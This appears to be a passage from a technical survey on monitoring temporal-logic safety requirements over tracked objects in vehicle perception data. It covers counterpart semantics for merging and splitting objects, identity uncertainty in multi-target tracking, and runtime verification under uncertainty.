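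Growing domains allow new objects to appear, but they don't allow elements to merge or split. In the version that Gadducci and Trotta describe, each state w has an outer domain D(w), the things one can talk about, and an inner domain d(w), the things that exist in w. If w′ can follow w, then D(w) ⊆ D(w′), but the inner domain may shrink. A pedestrian who walks out of view leaves the inner domain but stays in the outer one, so a variable can still refer to them. Reelay's "for every" covers all values seen so far, which is something like an outer domain, while STPL's quantifier ranges over an inner one.

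### A fixed domain with an existence flag

Platzer (2012), in *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, keeps the fixed domain and adds a flag. Engineers can use his logic to prove that systems of many moving agents are safe. For cars, the domain is an infinite set of possible cars, the same in every state. E(i) is 1 if car i exists and 0 if it does not, and only finitely many cars exist at a time. Quantifiers over existing cars are then abbreviations:

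- "Every existing car satisfies φ" is ∀i. (E(i) = 1 → φ).
- "Some existing car satisfies φ" is ∃i. (E(i) = 1 ∧ φ).

To create a car, the modelled system picks any i with E(i) = 0 and sets E(i) to 1. To remove car i, it sets E(i) to 0. In Platzer's example, a new car can join a road from a slip road only if its position and movement are compatible with those of every car already on the road. He proved that the cars never collide, however many join.

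Every possible car has a position, even before it exists, so "at least 2 metres away" and "not less than 2 metres away" remain equivalent, which they do not under STPL's missing-object rule.

But the flag does not solve the puzzle about item i, because E(i) = 0 covers both cars that have yet to arrive and cars that have left. A "new" car may therefore be one that left earlier. This does not affect Platzer's requirement that no two existing cars are in the same place, which concerns one state at a time. A requirement that a car never returns after leaving would need another flag to mark cars that have already been on the road.

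### Counterparts instead of identity

In 1968, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a theory in which nothing exists in more than one possible world. Whether you could have been a sailor depends on whether some world contains a counterpart of you, a sufficiently similar person, who is a sailor. Varzi (2003), in *Modal Logic 3.2*, lists eight axioms for the theory, none of which limits a thing to one counterpart per world.

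Under one axiom, nothing is a counterpart of anything else in its own world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis dropped this axiom in 1986. Without it, a detector's two boxes on the KITTI rider in frame 0 could be counterparts of each other.

Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, applies the same idea to time, arguing that people and other everyday objects are momentary stages. "She will be clear of the vehicle" is then true if the present stage has a later counterpart that is clear of the vehicle. A detection is much like a stage, because it belongs to one frame. The overlap test in the previous section is a counterpart relation based on similarity, and when two pedestrians walk side by side, it gives each of them two counterparts.

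Saul Kripke made the best-known objection to Lewis, which is that Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 US presidential election, would care whether *he* could have won, not whether someone like him could have. Sider (2006), in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, writes that philosophers no longer treat this objection as the last word, but that newer critics still need an answer. The objection does apply to a monitor that links detections only by similarity, because we care whether the pedestrian got away, and the monitor could be following someone else in the same coat. It has less force if the links record which detections show the same physical person.

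### Counterpart models and "next"

Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta define a counterpart model as a triple ⟨W, D, C⟩:

- W is a non-empty set of states, called worlds.
- D assigns a directed graph to each world. Its nodes and edges are the objects in that world.
- C assigns a set of relations to each pair of worlds, one relation for each way to get from one to the other in a single step. A relation that links two edges must also link their endpoints.

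A simple case of this is enough for a recording. The worlds are frames, the objects are nodes without edges, and there is one relation Cᵢ from each frame i to frame i + 1. If (k, m) is in Cᵢ, then m is a counterpart of k. Links chain, so an object in frame 2 is a counterpart of one in frame 0 if some object in frame 1 connects them. A label has meaning only within its frame, so two detections with the same number in different frames are unrelated unless a relation links them.

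For a formula with one object variable a, the clause for "next" is:

○φ is true at frame i with a = k if there is an m such that (k, m) ∈ Cᵢ and φ is true at frame i + 1 with a = m.

The value of the variable thus moves along a link. If there are several variables, the value of each moves to one of its own counterparts, so two variables can become equal or stop being equal over time. The formula a ≠ b ∧ ◇(a = b) is true of two objects that later merge. The formula a = b ∧ ○(a ≠ b) is true of an object that splits, because the values of the two variables can move to different parts. Neither formula can be true in STPL, where a = b always compares the same two stored labels.

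Gadducci and colleagues require a counterpart even for variables that φ does not mention, so ○(true) can hold while ∃a. ○(true) fails because the object assigned to a vanishes. They also mention the alternative of requiring counterparts only for the variables in φ. This would suit a monitor better, since a disappearing pedestrian should not affect a requirement about a car.

The negation of ○φ is true when no counterpart satisfies φ, including when no counterpart exists. To express this without a negation in front of "next", Gadducci and colleagues add an operator A, called "next-forall". Aφ is true if every counterpart in the next frame satisfies φ, or if there is no counterpart.

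"Always" and "eventually" also each have a "some counterpart" and an "every counterpart" form. The ordinary □φ requires some counterpart to satisfy φ in each frame, so it is no longer equivalent to ¬◇¬φ. The four forms correspond to the combinations of "always" or "eventually" with "there is" or "for every" in the earlier table. In that table, "there is" and "for every" differ only when the object is missing. Here, "some" and "every" also differ when an object has several counterparts.

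### Partial functions and relations

Gadducci and Trotta describe an earlier kind of counterpart model in which the links form a partial function, so each object has at most one counterpart in the next state. Such a model can represent every event in the table except splitting.

| Event | Links to the next frame | Partial function? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | none leads to 7 | yes |
| Deletion | none starts from 3 | yes |
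| Renaming | 1 → 4 | yes |
| Merging | 1 → 5 and 2 → 5 | yes |
| Splitting | 5 → 6 and 5 → 7 | **no** |

Renaming can undo an identity switch. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who stands near the vehicle for 3.0 seconds, the link 1 → 4 would let a counterpart version of formula (4) detect the long stay that the switch had hidden.

When an object splits, a partial function can either continue it as one part and treat the other as new, or delete it and create both parts. Either way, the function loses at least one link between the old object and its parts. Ordinary presheaves, a structure from category theory, use functions that run backwards in time. They map each later object to exactly one earlier object, so they allow splits but not merges or new objects. Gadducci and Trotta therefore use relational presheaves, whose theory is still developing, for example in *Realization of relational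 presheaves* (2025).

Relations have a cost. In ordinary temporal logic, a monitor can evaluate "until" one frame at a time because

φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ)).

Gadducci and colleagues show that this law fails when objects can split. Suppose an object satisfies φ and then splits into b and c. Part b satisfies φ, but neither it nor any of its later counterparts satisfies ψ. Part c does not satisfy φ, but its counterpart one frame later satisfies ψ. The left side is true because each frame has some counterpart with the required property. The right side is false because neither b nor c satisfies φ U ψ. A counterpart version of (4) could similarly combine two people's short stays into one long stay after their shared track splits. The law holds when the counterpart relations are partial functions. Gadducci and Trotta's 2021 paper states a version of the law for all relational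 presheaves, but the 2023 counterexample refutes that version.

Missed detections are another problem, because the relations link only consecutive frames. In the two-state puzzle, Gadducci and Trotta give item i no links, so it has no counterpart two steps later, even though the state then contains an item called i again. Similarly, a single missed detection would end a pedestrian's history. To avoid this, the model could include tracks that the tracker is still predicting, with a flag like Platzer's to show whether the detector found the object in the current frame.

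### Two pedestrians under one track

Suppose pedestrians P and Q walk together past a stopped vehicle. The perception system reports them separately, then as one detection, and then separately again. The requirement is that any pedestrian who comes within 3 metres must later be more than 5 metres away. With identifiers, this is

(10) □∀a. ((ped(a) ∧ d(a) < 3) → ◇∃b. (a = b ∧ d(b) > 5)).

With counterparts, the variable itself moves, so b is unnecessary:

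(11) □∀a. ((ped(a) ∧ d(a) < 3) → ◇(d(a) > 5)).

| Frame | Detections | Links to the next frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1: P at 2 m; 2: Q at 2 m | 1 → 1, 2 → 1 |
| 1 | 1: both, at 2 m | 1 → 1, 1 → 3 |
| 2 | 1: P; 3: Q | 1 → 1, 3 → 3 |
| 3 | 1: P; 3: Q | – |

The next table gives four possible endings. "Some counterpart" is formula (11). "Every counterpart" requires a frame in which the object has at least one counterpart and all of them are more than 5 metres away. The last column is explained below.

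| Ending | P in frames 2 and 3 | Q in frames 2 and 3 | Correct verdict | Same identifier | Some counterpart | Every counterpart | Every path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave | 7 m, 9 m | 7 m, 9 m | true | **false** | true | true | true |
| Only Q leaves | 4 m, 4 m | 7 m, 9 m | false | false | **true** | false | false |
| P leaves and returns, Q leaves later | 7 m, 4 m | 4 m, 7 m | true | **false** | true | **false** | true |
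| Both stay | 4 m, 4 m | 4 m, 4 m | false | false | false | false | false |

Bold marks a wrong verdict. Formula (10) is false in all four endings because identifier 2 disappears when the detections merge. If "there is" were changed to "for every", the requirement would be satisfied when identifier 2 is absent, but the verdict would depend on whether P or Q gets identifier 1 after they separate. If Q gets it and leaves, while P stands 4 metres away as object 3, the formula is true and the monitor misses the violation.

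Under the counterpart relation, each pedestrian in frame 0 has both P and Q as counterparts in frame 2. "Some counterpart" is therefore satisfied for both people as soon as one of them is more than 5 metres away. "Every counterpart" detects this violation, but it also reports a false one when P and Q are each more than 5 metres away at different times but never in the same frame. Gadducci and colleagues use a similar case to show that the step-by-step law also fails for their "every counterpart" version of "until".

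The "every path" column follows each chain of links separately. An object passes if it is more than 5 metres away now, or if it has at least one counterpart in the next frame and all its counterparts there pass. This rule gives the correct verdict for all four endings.

Unlike Gadducci and colleagues' own operator, both universal readings in the table require at least one counterpart. They suggest treating a finite recording as an infinite one whose graph is empty after the recording ends. Their version of "eventually, every counterpart" would then be true of every object, because no object has counterparts in an empty graph.

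### What the links cannot repair

Now suppose that P is 2 metres away in frame 0 and Q is 4 metres away, and that their shared detection in frame 1 is also at 4 metres. Only P has come within 3 metres, so only P has to get clear. After they separate, one person remains at 4 metres and the other walks away to 9 metres. The requirement holds if P left and is violated if Q left. If the detections and links are the same in both cases, every formula has the same truth value in both. The "some counterpart" formula is true in both cases, and the "every path" formula is false in both.

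Recognising P's coat after the separation alone would not fix this. Two links lead into the shared detection and two lead out, so chaining them connects each earlier pedestrian to both later ones. The model can keep P and Q apart only if frame 1 contains two objects that share one box. The engineer therefore has to decide whether the objects in the model are detections or the people they show.

The tracker, or a program that corrects its output, must also supply the right links. If it misses the split, it omits 1 → 3 and Q appears to be a new object. If P then leaves while Q stays at 4 metres, even the "every path" reading is true, although Q came within 2 metres and never moved clear. The universal readings prevent silent passes only if the relation includes every real continuation.

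Counterpart semantics makes these judgements explicit, so an engineer can inspect the links and correct them without changing the formula. It does not ensure that the judgements are correct. No existing software seems to evaluate counterpart formulas on video. Gadducci and colleagues implemented their logic in Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, but the user supplies the model and usually has to guide the proof by hand.

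### When one object really becomes two

P and Q were always two separate people, merged only in the data. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu et al., 2026) studies objects that physically merge and split. In one example, someone unscrews a moka pot, removes its filter and later puts the pot back together. The paper's dataset, VISTA, has 50 videos with 26,470 frames, in which annotators marked 124 assemblies and 132 disassemblies.

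The annotations form a graph much like a counterpart relation. Each node is an object in one frame, and each edge links an object to one in the next frame. In an assembly, at least two edges lead into the same node, and in a disassembly, at least two edges lead out of the same node. An edge can also have a description such as "unscrew".

Standard trackers may keep a single identifier when an object comes apart, or lose some of the parts. Better tracking within a one-to-one scheme would not solve this, because the collector, the filter and the base all come from the same pot, and if one of them keeps the pot's identifier, the others look like new objects. A requirement that a robot eventually move the pot off the stove has to specify whether it must move some part or every part.

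Gardenal and colleagues also present TIPO, a program that finds such events using an existing tracker. When an object's outline breaks into pieces, TIPO uses a segmentation model to outline the object again from points in each piece. If the model fills in the whole object from one piece, the object is probably still intact, as when a hand covers the middle of a pen. A multimodal language model then checks the most plausible proposal against the images.

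The table compares methods that all use the tracker SAM 2.1. A reported event counts as correct only if it has the right number of objects before and after, the right timing and sufficiently accurate outlines. All scores are in percent.

| Method | Outline accuracy (mean IoU) | Precision for events | Recall for events | F1 for events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlwaysPredict | 90.3 | 6.6 | 25.3 | 9.1 |
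| TubeletGraph | 88.1 | 23.2 | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| TIPO | 90.7 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 44.7 |

AlwaysPredict reports a split whenever an outline breaks apart and a merger whenever two outlines overlap enough. Its outlines are almost as accurate as TIPO's, but its links are much worse, so a high outline score does not mean a counterpart relation is reliable. TIPO misses about half of the events, and about half of those it reports are wrong. A monitor that used its links to check "every part" would therefore often overlook a part. TIPO also processes only 1.8 frames per second, while the videos run at 10 to 20.

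The videos come from two collections of people assembling things, one about IKEA furniture, and from the researchers' own recordings. They show that one-to-one identity can fail in the world as well as in the tracker, but not how often this happens in traffic. It does happen there when, for instance, a lorry uncouples its trailer or a cyclist dismounts and leaves the bicycle at the kerb. If a detector had reported the rider and bicycle as one object, "the cyclist eventually moves away" would be true of the rider but false of the bicycle.

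## Evaluating a formula when identities are uncertain

A counterpart relation, like a tracker's identifiers, records a single judgement about which detections show the same object. When two pedestrians in similar coats pass each other, the images may support two different judgements. A monitor can then evaluate the formula under each judgement and report whether the results agree.

### Verdicts over several assignments

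An assignment α gives an identifier to every detection in a recording D, with no repeats within a frame. Let D(α) be the resulting data stream, and let A be the set of assignments that fit the evidence. The three-valued verdict on a formula φ is

- **true** if φ is true on D(α) for every α in A,
- **false** if φ is false on D(α) for every α in A,
- **unknown** otherwise.

If a tracker also supplies a probability p(α) for each assignment, the probability that the formula holds is

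P(φ) = Σ p(α), summed over the assignments in A for which φ is true on D(α).

Renumbering a track from 3 to 7 throughout the recording doesn't create a new assignment, because STPL formulas contain variables rather than particular numbers. The verdicts "true" and "false" are safe from identity errors only if A includes the correct assignment, and detector errors can still make them wrong.

### Two pedestrians cross

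Two pedestrians cross paths near a stopped vehicle between 1 and 2 seconds. The tracker reports these distances:

| Time | ID 1 | ID 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 1 s | 4.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 4.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 3 s | 4.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 4 s | 6 m | 6 m |

The identifiers stayed with the same people with probability 0.7 and swapped at the crossing with probability 0.3. If they swapped, one pedestrian was at 4.5, 4.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 6 metres, and the other at 5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 6 metres.

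| Formula | Kept (0.7) | Swapped (0.3) | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Always at least 2 m away | true | true | true | 1 |
| (3) Moves beyond 5 m within 3 s | false | true | unknown | 0.3 |
| (4) No stay within 5 m for over 2 s | false | true | unknown | 0.3 |

Formula (1) is frame-local, so one evaluation is enough for any number of assignments. Formula (4) is cross-frame, so its result can depend on the assignment. If the identifiers stayed with the same people, someone remained within 5 metres for 3 seconds, but if they swapped, each person was that close for only about a second.

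The monitor has to evaluate the whole formula under each assignment, because separate verdicts on the parts are not enough to determine the result. Formulas (3) and (4) each hold with probability 0.3. The probability that both hold is also 0.3, rather than the 0.09 given by multiplying, because the same swap makes both true. The formula "(3) if and only if (4)" is true under both assignments, although the verdict on each side is unknown.

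A tracker that keeps only the most likely assignment discards this uncertainty. Here its monitor would report that (4) is violated. If the probabilities were reversed, it would report no violation, despite a 0.3 chance of one. Whether that chance justifies an alarm depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent.

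### How the number of assignments grows

If k pairs of people cross independently, there are 2ᵏ combinations of "kept" and "swapped". If nothing is known about who went where, n objects in one frame can match n objects in the next in n! ways. Allowing for objects that vanish and others that are new raises the number again:

| k or n | k crossings | n objects, all matched | n objects, some may vanish or be new |
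|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 1,546 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 234,662,231 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

The last two columns cover only one step between frames. Over m frames, there are (n!)ᵐ⁻¹ complete matchings, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ for 10 objects and three frames.

Most of these matchings would require people to jump across the street. In the drone experiments of *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity*, neither tracking method switched any identities when the drones stayed more than 5 metres apart. A monitor could therefore skip alternative matchings except after close encounters.

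Some formulas also split into independent parts. Formula (4) applies to each pedestrian separately, so if ten separate pairs cross, the monitor can evaluate two assignments for each pair and multiply the resulting probabilities. That takes 20 small evaluations instead of 1,024 large ones. If (4) holds with probability 0.9 for each pair, it holds for everyone with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This shortcut fails when the same people cross repeatedly, or when a formula compares people from different pairs.

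No general method avoids the growth. Pasula (1999) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Object Identification* that summing exactly over all matchings of observations to objects is a #P problem. #P is a class of counting problems, the hardest of which have no known efficient solution.

In practice, trackers discard unlikely assignments. Suppose the ones that remain have a total probability of m, and those among them that satisfy φ have a total of t. Then

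t ≤ P(φ) ≤ t + (1 − m).

For example, if a tracker keeps three assignments with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and φ is true under only the first two, then P(φ) is between 0.7 and 0.9, because the discarded assignments have a total probability of 0.2. Many trackers rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which would give the single value 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 instead of this range. If φ is true under every remaining assignment, we know only that P(φ) is at least m, the total probability of those assignments before rescaling. These bounds use only the evidence available when the tracker discarded the other assignments, and later images might have made one of them likely.

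### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

Multiple-hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps several assignments and postpones the choice between them. According to *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (2019), such a tracker stores a list of possible objects, each with a probability distribution for its state; a table showing which objects belong to which of K hypotheses; and a probability for each hypothesis. When new measurements arrive, each old hypothesis branches into several. The tracker weights each branch by the probability of the old hypothesis times the probability of the new matches, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that pruning keeps the resulting tree small.

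New evidence can therefore change the probability that a formula holds, even for events that have already happened. Suppose that after the crossing, the camera gets a clear view of one pedestrian's coat, and that this view has probability 0.2 if the identifiers did not swap and 0.8 if they did. The weights become 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which rescale to 0.37 and 0.63. The probability that (4) holds has risen from 0.3 to 0.63, although nobody's distance has changed.

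To use these hypotheses, a monitor needs their histories, because (4) depends on how long someone has been close and the stored distributions describe only where objects are now. The tracker must either save the matches behind each hypothesis or keep a separate copy of the monitor's state for each one.

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) also uses probabilities but combines the alternatives into one estimate per track. According to *State Estimation* (2026), it updates a track with a probability-weighted sum over all the measurements that might belong to it. In the crossing example, this puts track 1 at 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 4.8 metres and track 2 at 5.2 metres, ignoring the smoothing that a real filter adds. Formula (4) is then false at these positions, and the result omits the 0.3 probability that it holds.

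Averaging can change the verdict even on a formula about a single frame. With equal probabilities, both tracks would be at 5.0 metres, so "nobody is closer than 5 metres" would evaluate to true although someone stood at 4.5 metres. JPDA's error estimate grows when the alternatives disagree, but this doesn't affect a formula that uses only the position. JPDA's output is unsuitable for calculating P(φ), but it may still be a good source of identifiers, because JPDA made fewer identity switches than single-assignment matching in the drone experiments.

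### Random finite sets and whole trajectories

A random finite set is a random variable whose value is a finite set, so both the number of objects and their states are uncertain. In a labelled random finite set, each object also has a label unique within the set. *Labeled Random Finite Sets and the Bayes Multi-Target Tracking Filter* (2013) notes that discarding the labels gives the unlabelled version and leaves the distribution of the number of objects unchanged. *A Particle Multi-Target Tracker for Superpositional Measurements using Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2015) describes a common family of labelled distributions. Each is a weighted mixture that, under standard assumptions, keeps the same form after every prediction and new measurement.

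The distribution for a single frame is enough to compute the probability that a condition such as "at most three pedestrians are close" holds in that frame. *Multi-Target Tracking of Cooperating Swarms by an Ensemble Gaussian Mixture Filter* (2026) likewise notes that relabelling does not affect the distribution of quantities such as the number of objects. Computing the probability that the condition holds in *every* frame also requires knowing how the frames depend on each other.

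Evaluating a cross-frame formula requires knowing how identities in different frames depend on each other, which separate distributions for each frame leave out. In the crossing example, the pedestrian who started at 4.5 metres is at 4.5 metres with probability 0.7 at 2 seconds, and again with probability 0.7 at 3 seconds. The probability that both are true is 0.7, because there was no second crossing, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.49.

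García-Fernández, Svensson and Morelande (2016), in *Multiple target tracking based on sets of trajectories*, make this problem their starting point. They ask for the probability that the same plane was in city A at one time and is in city B now. The question has the form of a cross-frame formula:

(12) ◇∃a. (inA(a) ∧ ◇∃b. (a = b ∧ inB(b)))

In one example, two targets appear at the same moment and are arbitrarily labelled a and b. Their movements are perfectly known, but each frame's distribution gives both labellings a probability of one half. Someone who links the frames by label could conclude that the targets swap places at every step.

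A joint distribution over all labelled frames solves this, but in the example it has 2ᵏ⁺¹ terms for k frames, or 64 for five. García-Fernández and colleagues instead define a trajectory as a start time, a length and a sequence of states, and put a distribution on sets of trajectories. For the same five frames, this distribution has two terms. The probability of an event is the integral of the distribution over all the sets of trajectories in which the event occurs. A formula φ about positions and times defines such an event, so this approach can in principle give P(φ) when positions as well as identities are uncertain.

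This approach has limits for monitoring. A trajectory covers consecutive time steps, so it can continue through missed detections, but a person who leaves the scene and returns gets a new trajectory. The number of hypotheses also grows faster than exponentially, so the practical version needs pruning. Research on the labelled alternative has continued. For example, *Tractable Approximation of Labeled Multi-Object Posterior Densities* (2025) covers the whole sequence of labelled sets.

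Changing the representation does not add evidence about which object is which. *A Hybrid Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filter With Amplitude For Tracking Fluctuating Targets* (2022) tested labelled filters on radar targets whose paths intersect. Without signal-strength information, tracks 1 and 2 swapped targets halfway through. Filters that could distinguish the targets by signal strength kept the tracks correct.

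### Identity uncertainty

The same problem arises outside radar, in deciding which citations refer to the same publication. *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching* (Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, 2002) defines identity uncertainty as arising when objects lack unique identifiers or when an observer may not perceive the identifiers perfectly. The paper models how authors and titles become corrupted, and uses this model to infer which citations match.

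Earlier work by Huang and Russell used pairwise appearance probabilities, such as the chance that a car seen by one camera would look as it does to another. *Tracking Many Objects with Many Sensors* (Pasula, Russell and colleagues, 1999) shows that this does not scale to many sensors. With more than two observations, one has to estimate the object's intrinsic properties. Suppose three cameras see a grey, a blue-grey and a blue coat. Each neighbouring pair could plausibly be the same coat, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities ignores that all three images must come from a single coat. Estimating the coat's real colour takes this into account.

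When a formula φ follows a person through several gaps, a monitor that multiplies the probabilities of successive links may overestimate P(φ) if the person's appearance drifts a little at each step.

Some methods represent only the uncertainty about which track has which identity. For n objects, a full table of the possible assignments would need n! probabilities. *State-Space Abstractions for Probabilistic Inference* (2018) reviews two compact approximations. One uses a Fourier transform over permutations and works better when identities are very uncertain. The other stores a score for each pair of track and identity and works better when there is little uncertainty. *Directional Statistics on Permutations* (2010) reports that published Fourier methods had tracked at most 11 or 15 objects at once, while its own method handled simulated sets of 25 and 50. *Spectral methods* (2026) still describes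 the growth in the number of permutations as an obstacle.

The Fourier approximations keep the simplest correlations, such as "object i is in position j", and drop those that involve many objects at once. That could suffice for a formula about one person's current identity, but a formula about several people may depend on the dropped correlations.

### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

A tracker's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the crossings where it gives a 0.7 chance that the identifiers stayed with the same objects, they stayed in about 70 percent. MHT and random finite set methods calculate probabilities by Bayes' rule. These probabilities are correct if the models of motion, detection and appearance are correct and the tracker discards nothing, but a real tracker meets neither condition exactly. If the true rate in the crossing example were 90 percent, the probability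 that (4) holds would be 0.1 instead of 0.3.

Common tracking scores do not test whether the probabilities a tracker attaches to its assignments are accurate. The OSPA distance, which the radar experiments used, measures errors in positions, labels and the number of objects. *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA* (2025) presents a metric for trackers that report uncertainty. The metric accounts for uncertainty about whether an object exists and where it is, but counts track switches separately, so it does not check the assignment probabilities. One could test these directly by collecting annotated crossings, grouping them by the tracker's stated probability, and counting how often the identifiers in each group stayed with the same objects.

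Calibrating the links that a formula uses may be enough. *Uncertainty Quantification of Discrete Association Problems in Image Sequence-based Tracking* (2013) argues that the probability of a particular link is often more informative than the probability of a whole hypothesis, because many hypotheses can contain the same link. In the crossing example, only the links between 1 and 2 seconds affect (4).

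In *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, Li, Park and colleagues (2022) give a statistical guarantee instead of a probability for each assignment. For each pair of neighbouring frames, their method outputs a set of possible links between all same-class boxes whose IoU, the overlap measure that SORT uses, is at least τ. They choose τ from n annotated examples so that, with confidence 1 − δ, the set misses the true link in at most a share ε of cases. The chosen τ may give up to k* misses among the examples, where k* is the largest number for which the binomial probability of k* or fewer misses is at most δ when the true error rate is ε.

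For example, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 require at least 1,146 examples, and with exactly that many the method allows no misses. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent, but neighbouring frames of a video are closely related.

These sets could define A for the three-valued verdict, although Li and colleagues do not use them this way. The monitor would consider every assignment that uses only links in the sets. But the error rates add up across links. Following one pedestrian for 3 seconds at 10 frames per second takes 30 links, and with ε = 0.01 the chance that the sets contain all 30 true links is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 30 × 0.01 = 70 percent. A smaller ε requires larger sets, which produce more "unknown" verdicts, especially in crowds.

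### Runtime verification under uncertainty

Runtime verification, the field that studies monitors, has its own methods for incomplete data. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) keeps each unknown value as a symbol. Its introductory example sums the last three readings of a processor's load and requires the total to be at most 15. The first reading is missing but is assumed to lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

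A monitor that calculates with ranges can only place the fourth total between 12 and 20, so it can't reach a verdict. The symbolic monitor writes the missing reading as x. The third total is then x + 9, and the fourth is x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, which is a violation whatever the value of x. In general, a solver looks for values of the unknowns that would make the requirement true, and for values that would make it false. If it finds no values for one of these verdicts, the monitor can rule that verdict out. The monitor's memory use does not grow with the length of the recording for purely Boolean data or for linear arithmetic, but it may for a mixture of the two.

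The doubt here concerns values in a fixed list of named streams, not which object a value belongs to. With two pedestrians, one could still encode a possible swap as an unknown Boolean s. If near₁ and near₂ are the known answers for the two identifiers, then after the crossing the first pedestrian is close when

(near₁ ∧ ¬s) ∨ (near₂ ∧ s).

At a fixed frame rate, everything in this version of (4) is Boolean, so bounded memory is possible. The solver could rule out "false" for (1), but it could not rule out either verdict on (4). The encoding requires a fixed maximum number of people, and with n people it needs enough unknowns to describe n! permutations.

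Bollig's lecture notes in *Runtime Verification* (2026) give a more general definition. The monitor's verdict is "true" if the requirement holds on every execution that matches the observations, "false" if it fails on every one, and "?" otherwise. Replacing executions with identity assignments gives the three-valued verdict defined above. Bollig considers a fixed set of propositions, some hidden from the observer, so the notes do not cover uncertainty about objects.

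The notes also cover whether an observer will eventually find out about a hidden error. In one example system, an error always leads to a visible signal two steps later. In another, the observations are the same with or without an error, so the observer never finds out. Similarly, after two people cross paths, a later view of their different coats can show who is who, but if both wear the same uniform, the doubt may be permanent.

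An "unknown" can therefore have two causes, which *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) distinguishes. Either there is not enough information yet, or two executions look the same but the property holds in only one of them. If a pedestrian came close one second ago, (3) may be undecided because the deadline has not passed, and waiting will settle it. But waiting may never settle whether two people swapped, so a monitor should report the two cases separately.

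*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, September 2026) studies faults in the channel between a system and its monitor. Its logic, EDMon, has operators for states that the channel repeats, loses, reorders or corrupts, and can express whether a property is immune to such faults. EDMon is propositional and has no objects. One could treat a swap of identifiers as a corrupted state, but corruption can replace a state with any other. Formula (1) is immune to every change of identifiers but not to corruption, which could reduce a distance to below 2 metres. A useful extension would add a fault that only renames objects.

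*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) comes closer to handling uncertain identities. It lets an engineer declare that a monitor cannot tell certain propositions apart, which could include "pedestrian 1 is close" and "pedestrian 2 is close". But the declaration applies to the whole run, whereas when two pedestrians cross paths, their identities become uncertain only from a certain frame on. The table also lists two frameworks for uncertain events.

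| Work | What may be uncertain | Doubt about which object? |
|---|---|---|
| Kallwies and colleagues | values in named streams | only if the engineer encodes it |
| Bollig | hidden propositions and future events | no |
| Ferguson and colleagues | repeated, lost, reordered or corrupted states | no |
| Ferrando and Malvone | which of several fixed propositions holds | only between fixed names |
| *Exploiting Assumptions* | values, times and numbers of events | no |
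| *Out-of-order Streams* | gaps that later messages may fill | no |

The full titles of the last two are *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) and *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019).

### Joining tracking to temporal logic

No published method seems to evaluate a temporal formula with object quantifiers over several identity assignments. The closest work combines tracking with logical reasoning. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (2019) uses answer set programming, which finds solutions that satisfy a set of logical rules, to match detections to tracks and explain the scene at the same time. Its explanations use events such as an object appearing or disappearing. A later version, *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), selects the explanation that best balances likely matches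 with low penalties for events.

Such rules can improve the identifiers, but the program selects one best explanation rather than calculating probabilities for all of them. Adding the safety requirement to the rules would also be risky. If the program gave a higher rank to explanations in which nobody stays too long, it could choose a swap because it makes (4) true. The matching rules should describe how people and cameras behave, and the monitor should apply the requirement afterwards.

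A first experiment could use an existing logic, STPL. An MHT tracker that saves its histories could export each hypothesis as a separate data stream. An existing STPL monitor could then check every stream, and a short program could add up the probabilities of the hypotheses whose streams satisfy the formula. Researchers could compare these probabilities with the correct verdicts on annotated recordings and see whether "unknown" appears where a single-assignment monitor makes mistakes.

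## What can be checked and at what cost

Formula (4) requires that no pedestrian stays within 5 metres of the vehicle for more than 2 seconds. An engineer can ask three questions about it.

| Task | Question | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Does this recording satisfy the formula? | the formula and one data stream |
| Satisfiability | Could any recording satisfy it? | the formula alone |
| Proof | Does every run of this system satisfy it? | the formula and a model of the system |

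A monitor can always reach a verdict on a finite recording, because there are only finitely many frames and objects to try. No program can answer the second question correctly for every STPL formula. Proof can't be fully automated either, but people have used software to prove theorems that hold for any number of cars.

### Nested object variables

To evaluate an object quantifier, the monitor tries every object in the frame. If a quantifier over b is nested inside one over a, the monitor tries every pair of objects for a and b. With n objects per frame and k nested object variables, there are nᵏ combinations, so 20 objects and three variables give 20³ = 8,000. Only nesting multiplies the combinations. Formula (4) contains near(a) twice, each time with its own b, but neither b is in the scope of the other, so k is 2.

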